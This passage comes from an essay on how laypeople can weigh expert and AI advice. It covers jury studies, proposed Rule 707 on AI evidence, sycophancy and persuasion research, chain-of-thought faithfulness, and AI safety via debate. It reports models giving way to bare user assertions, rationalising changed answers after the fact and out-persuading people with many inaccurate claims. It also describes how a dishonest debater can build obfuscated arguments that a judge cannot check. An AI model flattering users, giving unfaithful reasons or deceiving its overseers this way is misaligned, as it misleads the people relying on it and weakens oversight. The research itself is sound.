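Results on cross-examination are mixed. Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert (1999) found that questions about an expert's methods did little to help mock jurors tell good research from bad in a simulated workplace harassment case. Austin and Kovera's *Cross-Examination Educates Jurors About Missing Control Groups in Scientific Evidence* (2015) had more success, as its title indicates. But a missing control group was the only flaw that jurors in the 2009 experiment had partly noticed on their own, so this success is weak evidence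 that a lawyer could teach jurors to recognise a confound.

Cross-examination may be more useful for showing how an expert reached an opinion. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes a lawsuit over a deadly explosion in Houston, in which the manufacturer 3M had hired an engineer as an expert. When the other side's lawyers questioned him before trial, he handed over about 350 pages of his exchanges with ChatGPT, including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The lawyers later called him as a witness and told the jury about his use of the chatbot. The jury awarded $61.5 million and assigned 3M 30% of the fault. The verdict doesn't show how much the disclosure mattered, but a juror can see without knowing engineering why a report that began with that request deserves less trust.

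### Opposing experts and the verdict

An opposing expert could help jurors in a way a lawyer cannot, by explaining exactly what is wrong with a study. But jurors may instead just trust both experts less. Suppose jurors believe an expert 70% of the time, whether the research is sound or flawed. If a rival's testimony lowers this to 40% only for flawed research, it has helped jurors tell flawed research from sound. If it lowers the figure to 40% for both, jurors have become more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart.

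Levett and Kovera (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors About Unreliable Expert Evidence*, tested which of these happens. Mock jurors read a transcript of a criminal trial, and the quality of the defence expert's research varied between versions. Some versions had no reply from a prosecution expert, some had a standard reply, and some had a reply that specifically addressed the defence expert's methods.

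The opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of all the expert testimony, but no better at recognising flawed research. Jurors also convicted more often when the prosecution had an expert, whether or not that expert discussed methods and whether or not the defence expert's research was sound. A defendant with good scientific evidence could therefore lose much of its benefit merely because the prosecution hired an expert who disagreed.

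Later experiments are more encouraging. *A Demonstrative Helps Opposing Expert Testimony Sensitize Jurors to the Validity of Scientific Evidence* (Jones and Kovera, 2015) found that an opposing expert made jurors more sensitive to the quality of research when a visual aid accompanied the testimony. Jurors may miss a methodological objection when they only hear it described, so how an expert explains a flaw could matter as much as whether the expert testifies at all.

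Mitchell and Garrett (2021), in *Battling to a Draw*, tested how 1,716 adults eligible for jury service responded when a defence expert answered a prosecution fingerprint expert. The defence expert either explained the general risk of error, said that the print was unsuitable for comparison, or compared the prints and excluded the defendant as the source. All three replies changed how people saw the fingerprint evidence, but the two that offered a new finding about the print worked better than the general warning. The study shows that a reply can persuade jurors, but not that they would resist a mistaken one, because they could not check the comparison themselves.

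Such experiments cast doubt on the Supreme Court's assumption that contrary evidence will reliably expose weak science, although they cannot reproduce a long trial in which twelve people discuss the evidence and know that their decision matters.

Jurors also have to reach a verdict when the experts leave them uncertain. As in most civil cases, the patient must show that her claim is more likely true than not. If the jurors distrust Weiss and Lind equally and have no other evidence of danger, she loses, even though nobody has shown that Hall was right. Equal distrust helps the side that does not have to prove the disputed point. That side can gain from a weak expert who only creates doubt, much like the lobbyists in Levy's climate example.

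### Court-appointed experts and concurrent evidence

Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge can appoint an expert who is independent of both sides. Saks says the drafters shared the common distrust of experts whom the parties choose, prepare and pay. They expected the power to work mainly as a threat, because party experts would be more careful if they knew the judge might appoint another expert.

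Judges seldom appoint their own experts. In a Federal Judicial Center study, Cecil and Willging (1993) found that only about one in five of the federal trial judges who replied had ever done so, although most thought that such an expert could be helpful. When they had, the outcome of the case nearly always agreed with the expert's advice. This could mean that the experts were usually right, or that nobody was able to dispute their advice.

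In 1996, Judge Sam Pointer appointed a panel of four scientists in the litigation over silicone breast implants. Two years later they reported that the evidence did not support a link between the implants and the immune-system and connective-tissue diseases at issue. A panel like this can review far more research than a jury could follow. But it takes time, and few cases are large enough to justify the expense.

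If a neutral cardiologist is right 80% of the time, a jury that always follows that cardiologist will be right just as often. A jury that picks the correct side in only 60% of disputes between experts hired by the parties would do better to defer. But a jury that always defers can't recognise the 20% of cases in which the neutral expert is wrong. Godden and Walton note that courts in continental Europe have relied on court-appointed experts and tended to defer to them. The parties' experts can still expose mistakes if the court lets them question the appointed expert.

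Australian courts developed concurrent evidence, which lawyers also call "hot-tubbing". Both sides keep their own experts, but the experts testify together. They usually meet before the hearing and write a joint statement of what they agree and disagree about. At the hearing, the judge leads a discussion in which each expert can comment on the other's answers and ask questions. Lawyers may still question them. Weiss could ask Lind about a detail of the tracing that a lawyer would not have noticed, and Lind would find it harder to give another cardiologist a vague reply.

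The Civil Justice Council (2016), an advisory body in England and Wales, reviewed the procedure there and found that most judges and lawyers who had used it thought it improved the evidence and saved time. Such surveys measure satisfaction but not whether judges chose the right expert, because nobody independently established who was right. They also mostly cover civil judges sitting without juries, so they are poor evidence about how jurors would respond.

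The joint statement is probably the most useful part for a layperson. If Weiss and Lind agree on what the tracing shows and dispute only how often the disorder causes strokes, the jury has a much narrower question to decide. An appointed expert is more useful when the parties' experts will not agree even on basic points like what the tracing shows. Concurrent evidence does not remove the experts' financial interests, and it may favour the more confident speaker.

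### Proposed Rule 707 and machine-generated evidence

Suppose Weiss is unavailable, and the patient instead offers a printout from an AI system that classified her tracing as dangerous. A technician can testify that she entered the tracing and printed the answer, but she does not know how the system works. Rule 702 clearly covers an expert who relies on AI, but it may not cover this technician. In a summary reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), law professor Jeffrey Bellin describes the same gap, saying that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant committed the crime.

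The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. Machine output offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if Rule 702 would apply to the same conclusion from a witness. The first version of the proposal exempted basic scientific instruments such as thermometers. The committee voted 8–1 to recommend the rule for public comment, with the Justice Department voting against.

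Comments on the proposed rule closed in February 2026. Opponents thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports a fear that the rule would cover ordinary location data and surveillance footage. Others worried that poorer litigants could not afford the experts it would require. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, the Justice Department argued in a letter that existing rules made the proposal largely unnecessary. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

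The committee revised the draft in May 2026 to cover "artificial intelligence" instead. The patient would have to notify Hall's lawyers in advance and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its answer. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as validation tests showing a low error rate. Under the committee's accompanying note, judges would ask whether the training data represented people like the patient, whether independent evaluators had tested the system, and whether anyone could reproduce the result. These questions mostly concern the system's track record, which a judge may find easier to assess than its internal workings.

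The note says judges should usually exclude a system's conclusions if nobody can explain how it reaches them. An expert could overcome this by describing the system's training and presenting good validation results. The note also suggests warning jurors that machine output can be wrong, because they will not see anyone cross-examine the system. A lawyer could type questions into a chatbot, but it would not be under oath, and its explanation might not describe how it reached the original conclusion.

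Rule 707 is not in force. The committee decided in May to consult technical experts before seeking further public comment, and it held panels on 15 October 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), the panelists struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By 3 November, officials were moving closer to shelving the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

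## Questioning a single AI adviser

Outside a courtroom, no judge screens an AI system's advice to a layperson, and no opposing expert responds to it. The patient can give a chatbot the clinic's report on her tracing and read within seconds that her skipped beats are harmless. She can then object as often as she likes, which a busy doctor might not allow, but it is less clear what she may conclude from the replies.

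### Testimony or instrument reading

The patient might start with the default trust that Burge grants to speakers if the chatbot is a kind of witness, but if it is more like a thermometer, she first needs to know that someone has checked its readings. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, explains that most definitions of testimony exclude AI output because they require the speaker to intend to communicate something. An intention is a mental state, and Bell presumes that present AI systems have no mental states.

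The instrument view fits those definitions, but unlike a thermometer, an AI adviser can give reasons and reply to objections. Some philosophers have therefore changed the concepts. Ori Freiman coined the term "AI-testimony" for output that resembles testimony. An epistemic authority is usually a person who can inform others through testimony because she knows more than they do. Rico Hauswald redefined the term to include AI systems, pointing out that people already defer to some things that have no beliefs.

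Bell doubts that new definitions help much with practical questions, such as which of two disagreeing AI systems to rely on. He would model the AI system as a human testifier, much as scientists reason about one thing by analogy with another. The analogy supports only conclusions that depend on properties the system and a human adviser share. Seger's dissertation, *Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust*, similarly uses the relation between novice and expert to find out how users could justify believing AI output. Seger warns that explanations from either a human expert or an AI system may not help, because a novice usually can't tell whether they support the answer.

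Whatever label we give it, the output can be evidence about the patient's heart in the same way as Dr. Lind's opinion was. The label mainly affects whether she starts by trusting the output. Burge's default applies to people, and extending it to a machine would take a separate argument, so it is safer to look for evidence of reliability first.

### Which cues carry over

Of the ways to judge a human expert, track record carries over best to an AI system, because the patient can ask it dozens of questions in an evening, more than a cardiologist would allow. But Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) point out in *SLMJURY* that companies may change a model without telling its users, so the record can go out of date.

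Exam results are the closest thing an AI system has to credentials, but they measure how often it answers correctly when nobody argues with it, and the patient will argue with it.

An AI system earns no fee, but its developer wants customers to come back. Training can also lead the system to favour agreement with the user, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), Sharma and colleagues traced sycophancy partly to the human judgements used in training, which reward agreement. It differs from an ordinary conflict of interest because it has no fixed direction. If Weiss is paid for every prescription, the patient knows which way to correct for it, but a sycophantic system leans towards whatever she already seems to believe.

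Most signs of sincerity in human advisers don't carry over to an AI. Richard Muller's change of mind about the climate was some evidence partly because he had publicly defended the other view. A chatbot has no such public position to give up when it admits a mistake. Goldman's dialectical superiority, in which one side rebuts the other's arguments and the other fails to, is also a poor way to judge a system that can produce a rebuttal to almost anything.

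### Fluent replies

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, showed how easily language models argue for answers they would not give themselves. They took 2,052 multiple-choice questions from a test covering 57 subjects and told seven models to write arguments for the wrong options. For 59% to 89% of the questions, depending on the model, the model answered correctly but also wrote at least one argument for a wrong option. The patient's chatbot could probably write a coherent case for Hall's diagnosis and another for Weiss's.

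De Wynter and Yuan (2025) argue in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* that debating well does not require much understanding either. They collected 51 debates, 38 of them between a person and a model. In those 38, annotators rated 51% of the model's arguments as particularly good, compared with 31% of the person's. When the researchers asked models to assess the same debates, the scores often disagreed with the annotators', and the side with the higher total was the declared winner only 55% of the time, compared with 73% for humans. But the models that judged the debates had not taken part in them, so the study doesn't show that the same model can argue well with little understanding.

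The best evidence on persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. The table compares each group's effect with that of a chat about a neutral topic.

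| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 8 more hours, using the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

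In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI system by 21.3 pence. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

The AI systems seem to have won by saying more. They wrote about 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the systems to human length and speed, the number of claims fell to about 12 and their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up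 had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

For the patient, feeling convinced by a long reply is therefore weak evidence that the reply is right. Among participants who opposed a policy at first, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system. If the same system could also convert 48% of the opposite policy's opponents, a convert's new opinion would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so it would be no evidence for either policy. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test the opposite policies, and such questions have no answer key, so nobody knows the real ratio. But accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, which suggests that the ratio may not be far above 1.

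Knowing that the adviser is an AI system may offer little protection. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. De Wynter and Yuan did find that people were more critical when they knew or suspected that they were dealing with an AI, but their sample was small.

### Giving way to an objection

If the patient tells the chatbot that she thinks her heartbeat is dangerous, it may change its answer just because she said so. But if she mentions a medicine she had left out, the chatbot should take it into account. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats sycophancy about facts as a failure of this useful process, in which the model gives a user's unsupported claim too much weight. Removing the failure might therefore make a model less responsive to information in general.

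Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, measured the effect in eight models. They found multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed, and presented the second model's answer to the first as an objection. The first model was originally right in about half the cases. In some conditions, a user raised the objection in the same conversation, with or without an argument. In another, the model saw both answers side by side and had to choose the better one.

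The middle columns of the table give average results. The last two are calculated from those averages, for someone who starts at even odds on which answer is right.

| How the model met the objection | Switched when first right | Switched when first wrong | Chance the objection is right if it switches | Chance the first answer is right if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side | 31.1% | 55.7% | 64% | 61% |
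| User gives a full argument | 45.2% | 66.4% | 59% | 62% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" and names another answer | 42.5% | 64.5% | 60% | 62% |
| User asserts what the answer "should be" | 75.7% | 92.9% | 55% | 77% |

The bare assertion changed answers most often, but those changes were the least informative. When a model gave way, the chance that the objection was right rose only from 50% to 55%. A refusal was more informative, because models refused much more often when their original answer had been right. These averages cover very different systems. Llama 3.3 70B accepted the assertion about 98% of the time whether its original answer had been right or wrong, so its agreement was no evidence that the objection was right. GPT-4.1 accepted it 47% of the time when its original answer had been right and 82% of the time when it had been wrong.

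Newer models still abandon correct answers when shown an argument for a wrong one, even with no sign that a person disagrees. Nikeghbal and colleagues showed each model such an argument after it had answered correctly. The models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers, and GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%. The researchers had turned off the settings that let models reason at length before answering, so the figures may be worse than a user would see with them on.

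A generally capable model can still be easily swayed by a wrong suggestion. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compared three ways of presenting models with such a suggestion, and accuracy fell by 7%, 11% and 34% of its original level. Some of the best performers became highly vulnerable when they were shown a misleading, model-written justification.

An objection with no content seems to do only harm. *Not One Belief* found that empty challenges made models abandon correct answers but did not correct wrong ones, and neither did asking again. Wrong answers often improved in Kim and Khashabi's experiment, but there the objection named the correct answer. The patient should therefore object only when she has something to add, such as a fact about herself or the reason Weiss gave. If the chatbot then changes its answer, she should examine the reason it gives and not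 treat the change itself as evidence that Weiss is right.

### Stated reasons and real ones

The reasons an AI system gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the process behind the answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) lists two common failures: giving reasons that played no part in the answer and leaving out something that did. A model may also settle on its answer before it writes any reasoning, which *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) investigates.

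The objection experiments show how readily models invent reasons after the fact, as people also do. Kim and Khashabi read their conversation logs and found that models distorted or dropped their original reasoning to match the user's objection, and seldom apologised for a mistake. A patient reading only the final reply would see a tidy argument for the new answer and no sign that her own message had prompted it.

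Models also can't reliably judge reasoning that they are told is their own. When Nikeghbal and colleagues gave models an argument for a wrong answer and said the models had written it in an earlier session, the share of correct answers the models abandoned rose by an average of 7 percentage points.

This weakens one of the patient's tests of Dr. Hall, which was whether he became less sure after losing one of his reasons. She can test a chatbot's stated reasons more directly. Suppose it says that the beats are harmless because she is 35 and has no family history of heart disease. She can open a new conversation, describe the same tracing in a woman of 70 whose father died of a heart disorder, and ask again. If the chatbot gives the same answer with the same confidence, age and family history probably didn't affect its first answer, unless it can point to another reason that is sufficient alone.

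An unfaithful explanation can still contain true and useful claims. If the chatbot cites a guideline that covers her case, the guideline counts in favour of the answer whether or not it influenced the chatbot. But she has to check the guideline, because the chatbot's mention of it is little evidence of how it reached its conclusion.

### What makes people defer

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) asked whether people accept AI advice because they find its reasons good or because the AI recommended it. They used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 after finding a buyer who would pay $300. Participants marked what should be done on a 100-point scale between the selfish option and the generous one.

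In the first study, 189 people read advice written by GPT-4o. Half thought it came from a human philosopher. Answers were about 13 points closer to the selfish option after selfish advice than after generous advice, and the supposed author made no significant difference. Participants still rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI system.

In the second study, 490 people tried out an "AdviceAI" before it advised them on a dilemma. It gave some people sensible answers and others absurd ones, such as telling a person whose teammates weren't doing their share of a project to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy potted plants. People rated the sensible version at 38 and the absurd one at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50. Both versions then gave the same advice on the dilemma, and it influenced people about equally. Given the margin of error, the absurd version's bad record could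 have reduced the effect of its advice by at most about a fifth.

The third study, with 663 people, gave the system a good record in every group and varied its reasons for recommending the selfish option. One group read ordinary reasons, while another read a recommendation followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma. Both groups moved towards the selfish option, by about 8 points on average, with no significant difference between them. A third group read absurd reasons, including a warning that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated, and moved 7 points the other way. The researchers had not predicted this result and treat it cautiously.

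Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice as long as it seems good enough, and stop deferring when something in it looks plainly wrong. Their comparison of advice given with ordinary reasons and advice given with none may understate the effect good reasons can have, because it used only the selfish advice. Participants in the first study had rated the quality of that advice at 39 out of 100, compared with 79 for the generous advice.

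The philosophers mainly worry that people who defer on moral questions do not develop their own judgement. They argue that people should weigh the reasons for themselves, since a good reason is good even if it comes from a system with no concern for truth. That works for the laptop, but the patient cannot weigh reasons about her tracing, so it is sensible for her to defer if the source is reliable. The second study is therefore more troubling for her, because people ignored the system's past performance, which is the cue that carries over best from judging human experts. Looking for obvious mistakes will not protect her from a plausible wrong answer.

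### A procedure for the patient

She can start by testing the system on questions like hers whose answers she already knows or can look up afterwards. Questions from a popular quiz would be a poor test because the answers may have been in the training data. Old clinic letters about her relatives' heart problems, with the names removed, might be better if later events showed which diagnosis was right. She should decide in advance what will count as an error, and ask each question in neutral words in a new conversation.

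Suppose she asks 20 representative questions and the system gets them all right. To find the highest error rate that this result leaves reasonably open, she can ask how high the rate could be while still giving a 5% chance of 20 correct answers in a row. Writing p for the error rate,

$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

An adviser that answers all 20 test questions correctly could still have an error rate as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. With one mistake in 20, that upper limit is about 22%. The questioner would need 59 correct answers without a mistake to bring the limit below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

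The 14% error rate is an upper limit, not a best guess, and even at that rate the system would be more reliable than a cardiologist who is right 80% of the time. But the calculation holds only for questions like the ones she tested. Her tracing is probably harder than average, since two cardiologists disagree about it, and a system that rarely errs on ordinary cases might err often on cases like hers. If she can find only five suitable questions, the upper limit is 45% even if the system answers them all correctly.

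Next, she can open a fresh conversation and ask for the strongest argument that her heartbeat is dangerous. This gives her objections she would not have thought of, but a good argument doesn't show that the first answer was wrong, since models can argue for wrong answers. In a third conversation, she can present both arguments, without saying which she believes or where either came from, and ask which is better supported. Kim and Khashabi recommend this kind of comparison in a new session because it gave the largest net gain in accuracy of the methods they tested. She should also try the two arguments in the opposite order, in case the order affects the result.

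She should then ask what she could observe or look up if the answer were right, as she did with the two doctors. With an AI system, she also has to limit the number of claims. If a reply contains 37 claims and seven are false, checking five at random would miss all seven about a third of the time. She would do better to ask for a short answer and the two or three claims it depends on most, then open the guideline or study cited for each. The system may have misquoted the document, or the document may not exist.

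Finally, she should consult someone who didn't get their answer from the chatbot, such as a pharmacist or her family doctor. She should describe her symptoms and ask for an opinion before mentioning the chatbot. If she shows them the chatbot's reply first, she may only learn that another person found it persuasive. Experiments on consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer, measure how well people judge one-sided arguments.

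### When several AI models agree

A second chatbot may not be an independent source, because two models can easily make the same mistake. Their developers train them on much of the same text, often with similar methods. The patient may also give both the same faulty description of her tracing. As in Goldman's guru example, their agreement may therefore add little evidence, even if neither model copies the other.

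Laddha and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They gave 16 small language models a question, the reference answer and a student model's solution, and asked whether the solution was correct. The best judge was right 89.55% of the time. They then formed juries of three from the five best judges and took the majority verdict. If three judges who are each right 89% of the time made mistakes independently, their majority would be right about 97% of the time, but in the experiment voting improved accuracy by only 0.06%.

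The judges must therefore have made most of their mistakes on the same items. All five came from two families of models, so more varied juries might have done better. Some of the shared mistakes may have come from errors in the answer key or from questions with no clear answer. The result comes from small models marking other models' work, so the patient can't use it to work out exactly how much to discount agreement between two large chatbots about her heart.

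An invented example shows how large the discount could be. Suppose two models are each right about 90% of yes-or-no questions, and the first says that her heartbeat is harmless. If the second agrees, the chance that the first is right rises from 90% to about 99% if their mistakes are independent, but only to about 93% if the second is also wrong on 60% of the questions the first gets wrong.

Disagreement is more informative. If the second model answers "dangerous", the chance that the first is right falls from 90% to 50%, because the two are equally reliable and one of them must be wrong. A second model can therefore alert the patient that she needs to look further, even though its agreement would reassure her very little. She should ask it without showing it the first model's reply, since a persuasive wrong argument often works on other models too. For each question, Nikeghbal and colleagues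 picked the most effective wrong argument that any of their models had written. Models abandoned correct answers up to 23.6 percentage points more often when they faced these arguments than when they faced arguments they had written themselves.

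## Setting up a debate for a lay judge

When two chatbots disagree about the patient's tracing, she can make them argue with each other instead of asking a third. Under a debate protocol, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check directly. Much of the later theory is an attempt to repair weaknesses in their protocol.

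### The 2018 protocol

Papers on debate usually call the two systems Alice and Bob. In the 2018 version they play a game:

1. Alice and Bob both see a question.
2. Each of them states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who wins.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses.

In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, Bob wins, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. The debate therefore follows a single line of argument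 instead of covering everything for and against each place.

The judge's verdict is the only reward, so training makes each debater better at whatever wins verdicts. This is useful only if true answers tend to win. Irving and colleagues therefore assume that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they accept that only experiments can show where this holds. If the assumption holds, a debater's best strategy is to give the true answer and defend it. The debaters choose their own answers, and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood as a lawyer sometimes does.

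Once training has taught a system to answer truthfully, it can answer new questions without a debate. The patient would then benefit from debates that other people had judged. If she instead tells two ordinary chatbots to argue in front of her, the debate lacks the incentive that training provides, because her verdict doesn't reward or penalize either chatbot.

The paper's one experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that could see only six pixels of each picture. The debaters saw the whole picture, named different digits, and took turns revealing pixels. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, but the honest debater won 88.9% of debates. That figure fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, which is a good reason to make debaters commit to an answer. The experiment is only weak evidence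 about spoken or written argument, because the judge was a program and the debaters could not lie about a pixel.

### Why a short debate can settle a large question

Irving and colleagues explain the power of debate with complexity theory, which sorts questions by how much computing they take to answer. They replace the human judge with a program that can do only a moderate amount of work. Alone, this judge can answer only fairly easy questions. If Alice supplies an answer with a proof, the judge can also deal with questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. If Bob may reply, Alice's case has to survive every reply he could make. Each further exchange adds another layer:

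$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

Here q is the question, the x's are the debaters' statements and H is the judge's verdict. The formula means that Alice can make an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make another, and so on until the judge agrees with her.

The paper proves that for any question in a class called PSPACE, there is a judge of this limited kind for whom the right answer wins, provided that longer questions may have longer debates and both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE contains every question that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if the calculation took longer than the age of the universe. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE goes far beyond what the judge could check from a single proof, although nobody has proved it.

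The paper illustrates this with a count of prime numbers. There are 82,025 primes below 1,048,576. Suppose Alice falsely says there are 82,026. She must then say how many are in each half of the range, perhaps 43,390 in the lower half and 38,636 in the upper half. The judge checks that these add up to her total. Bob says the second figure is wrong, so Alice has to split the upper half in the same way. After 20 splits only one number is left, say 1,018,081, which Alice has counted as prime. Bob points out that it equals 1,009 × 1,009, and the judge confirms this with a calculator.

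An argument that splits in two at each of 20 levels has 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, end points. The judge followed one 20-step path and checked only its end point. If Alice had given the correct total, Bob could not have won, because she could have given a true count for whichever half he challenged.

Irving and colleagues call such results analogies and do not expect real systems to answer everything in PSPACE. The debaters will not play perfectly, which is one reason for caution. If Bob picks the wrong half even once, he may end up in a part of the range that Alice counted correctly. If he picks the right half 95% of the time, he will reach the false end point in only 36% of debates. Even at 99% per split, he will miss it in almost one debate in five.

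### What kind of reason the judge gets

At the end of the debate, the judge has direct evidence about one step. If that step is false, Alice has made a false statement, and any argument that needed the step has failed. If it is true, the judge has confirmed only one end point in a million. To accept Alice's conclusion, the judge must infer that Bob would have led the debate to a false step if there had been one.

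How much this inference supports Alice depends on how good Bob is at finding flaws. Suppose a sound argument always survives the debate, and Bob exposes a flawed one with probability d. An argument's survival then has a likelihood ratio of

$$\frac{1}{1-d}$$

The table shows what this means for a judge who starts at even odds on whether the argument is sound.

| How often Bob exposes a flawed argument | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after the argument survives |
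|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 99% |
| 82% (picks the right half 99% of the time, over 20 splits) | 5.5 | 85% |
| 36% (picks the right half 95% of the time, over 20 splits) | 1.6 | 61% |
| One time in a million (picks an end point at random) | 1.000001 | 50% |

The judge's reason is therefore partly direct and partly indirect. It resembles Goldman's dialectical superiority but can be better founded, because a debate's designers can reward Bob for finding Alice's mistakes, while a patient watching two doctors has to guess whether Weiss is trying hard to find Hall's. The designers can also match the debaters in ability by using the same model for both. Irving and colleagues recommend this because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute.

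The drawback of matching is that if the model is wrong about what a feature of the tracing means, neither Alice nor Bob will challenge the claim. A debate lets a layperson check one step herself, but she cannot see how the debaters were trained, so she still relies on the developers' testimony that Bob is motivated and able.

She also has to follow the steps. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which the last disputed inference contains words the judge has never seen. She may still be able to check such an inference. If both debaters agree that every tracing with a delta wave needs a second recording, and that hers has a delta wave, she can see that hers needs a second recording without knowing what a delta wave is. Irving and colleagues admit that readers will feel uneasy about this, and ask whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks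 logical. They also warn that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion.

Some questions do not narrow down to a single step. Hall's opinion, for example, may rest on ten weak signs that are convincing only together. The paper suggests that one debater could summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary, but it leaves open whether this gives the right answer in general.

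### Obfuscated arguments

Bob may know that an argument is wrong and still be unable to find the mistake. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported running into this problem when people debated physics questions. They call an argument obfuscated if it is long and contains a few flawed steps that neither debater can locate.

Suppose Alice gives a 1,000-step argument that the patient's heartbeat is dangerous. Bob has good reasons of his own to think it is harmless, so he knows Alice has gone wrong somewhere. Exactly one step is flawed, but neither of them knows which. Bob can honestly say only that each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the flawed one. If he picks a step at random, the judge will find nothing wrong with it 99.9% of the time, and Alice will win.

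Bob can protest that there must be a flaw somewhere, but Alice could have said the same if he had given a sound 1,000-step argument, so the judge could not tell the two cases apart. Her confidence should grow only slowly as she checks more steps. If she starts at even odds and finds no mistake in 100 randomly chosen steps, she should be only about 53% confident that the argument is sound. She would have to check about 950 steps to reach 95%.

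Barnes and Christiano describe how Alice can construct an argument like this without knowing where its flaw is. She picks a subclaim that has about an even chance of being true if her answer is false. She argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies her answer. If her answer is false, at least one of these two statements is false, but Bob may not know which. Alice can support each statement with another pair chosen the same way, and after ten rounds the argument ends in 1,024 statements.

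Barnes and Christiano's simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know is not prime, although its factors are unknown. A dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that these claims cannot both be true, but can't say which is false without learning something about the factors. They think a judge could recognize this particular trick, because finding factors is known to be much harder than testing for primes.

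The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones, because the honest arguments were also long and fragile. Some had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. The two sides could disagree over whether an end point was certain or 96% likely, a finer distinction than most judges can make. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for all of the physics questions they were studying. Their work shows that the tactic is available, but they did not report how often it deceived a judge.

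They also see a wider problem, which is that experts can often be 90% confident of something without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check. A cardiologist who has read 10,000 tracings may recognise a harmless one at a glance. In a debate, she would have to break this judgement into small steps, and the argument might be long, unfamiliar to her and harder to defend than the judgement.

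Barnes and Christiano conclude that a debate can be trusted when the argument is short enough for someone to find a single flaw, or when the argument fails only if it contains many flaws. For example, if a 1,000-step argument would fail only if at least 200 steps were wrong, checking 20 steps at random would expose a failed argument about 99% of the time.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid obfuscated arguments by making Alice write out her whole argument in advance, in steps a person could judge. Bob reads the argument and points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find a flaw by reading carefully, because Alice has left no step to explain later.

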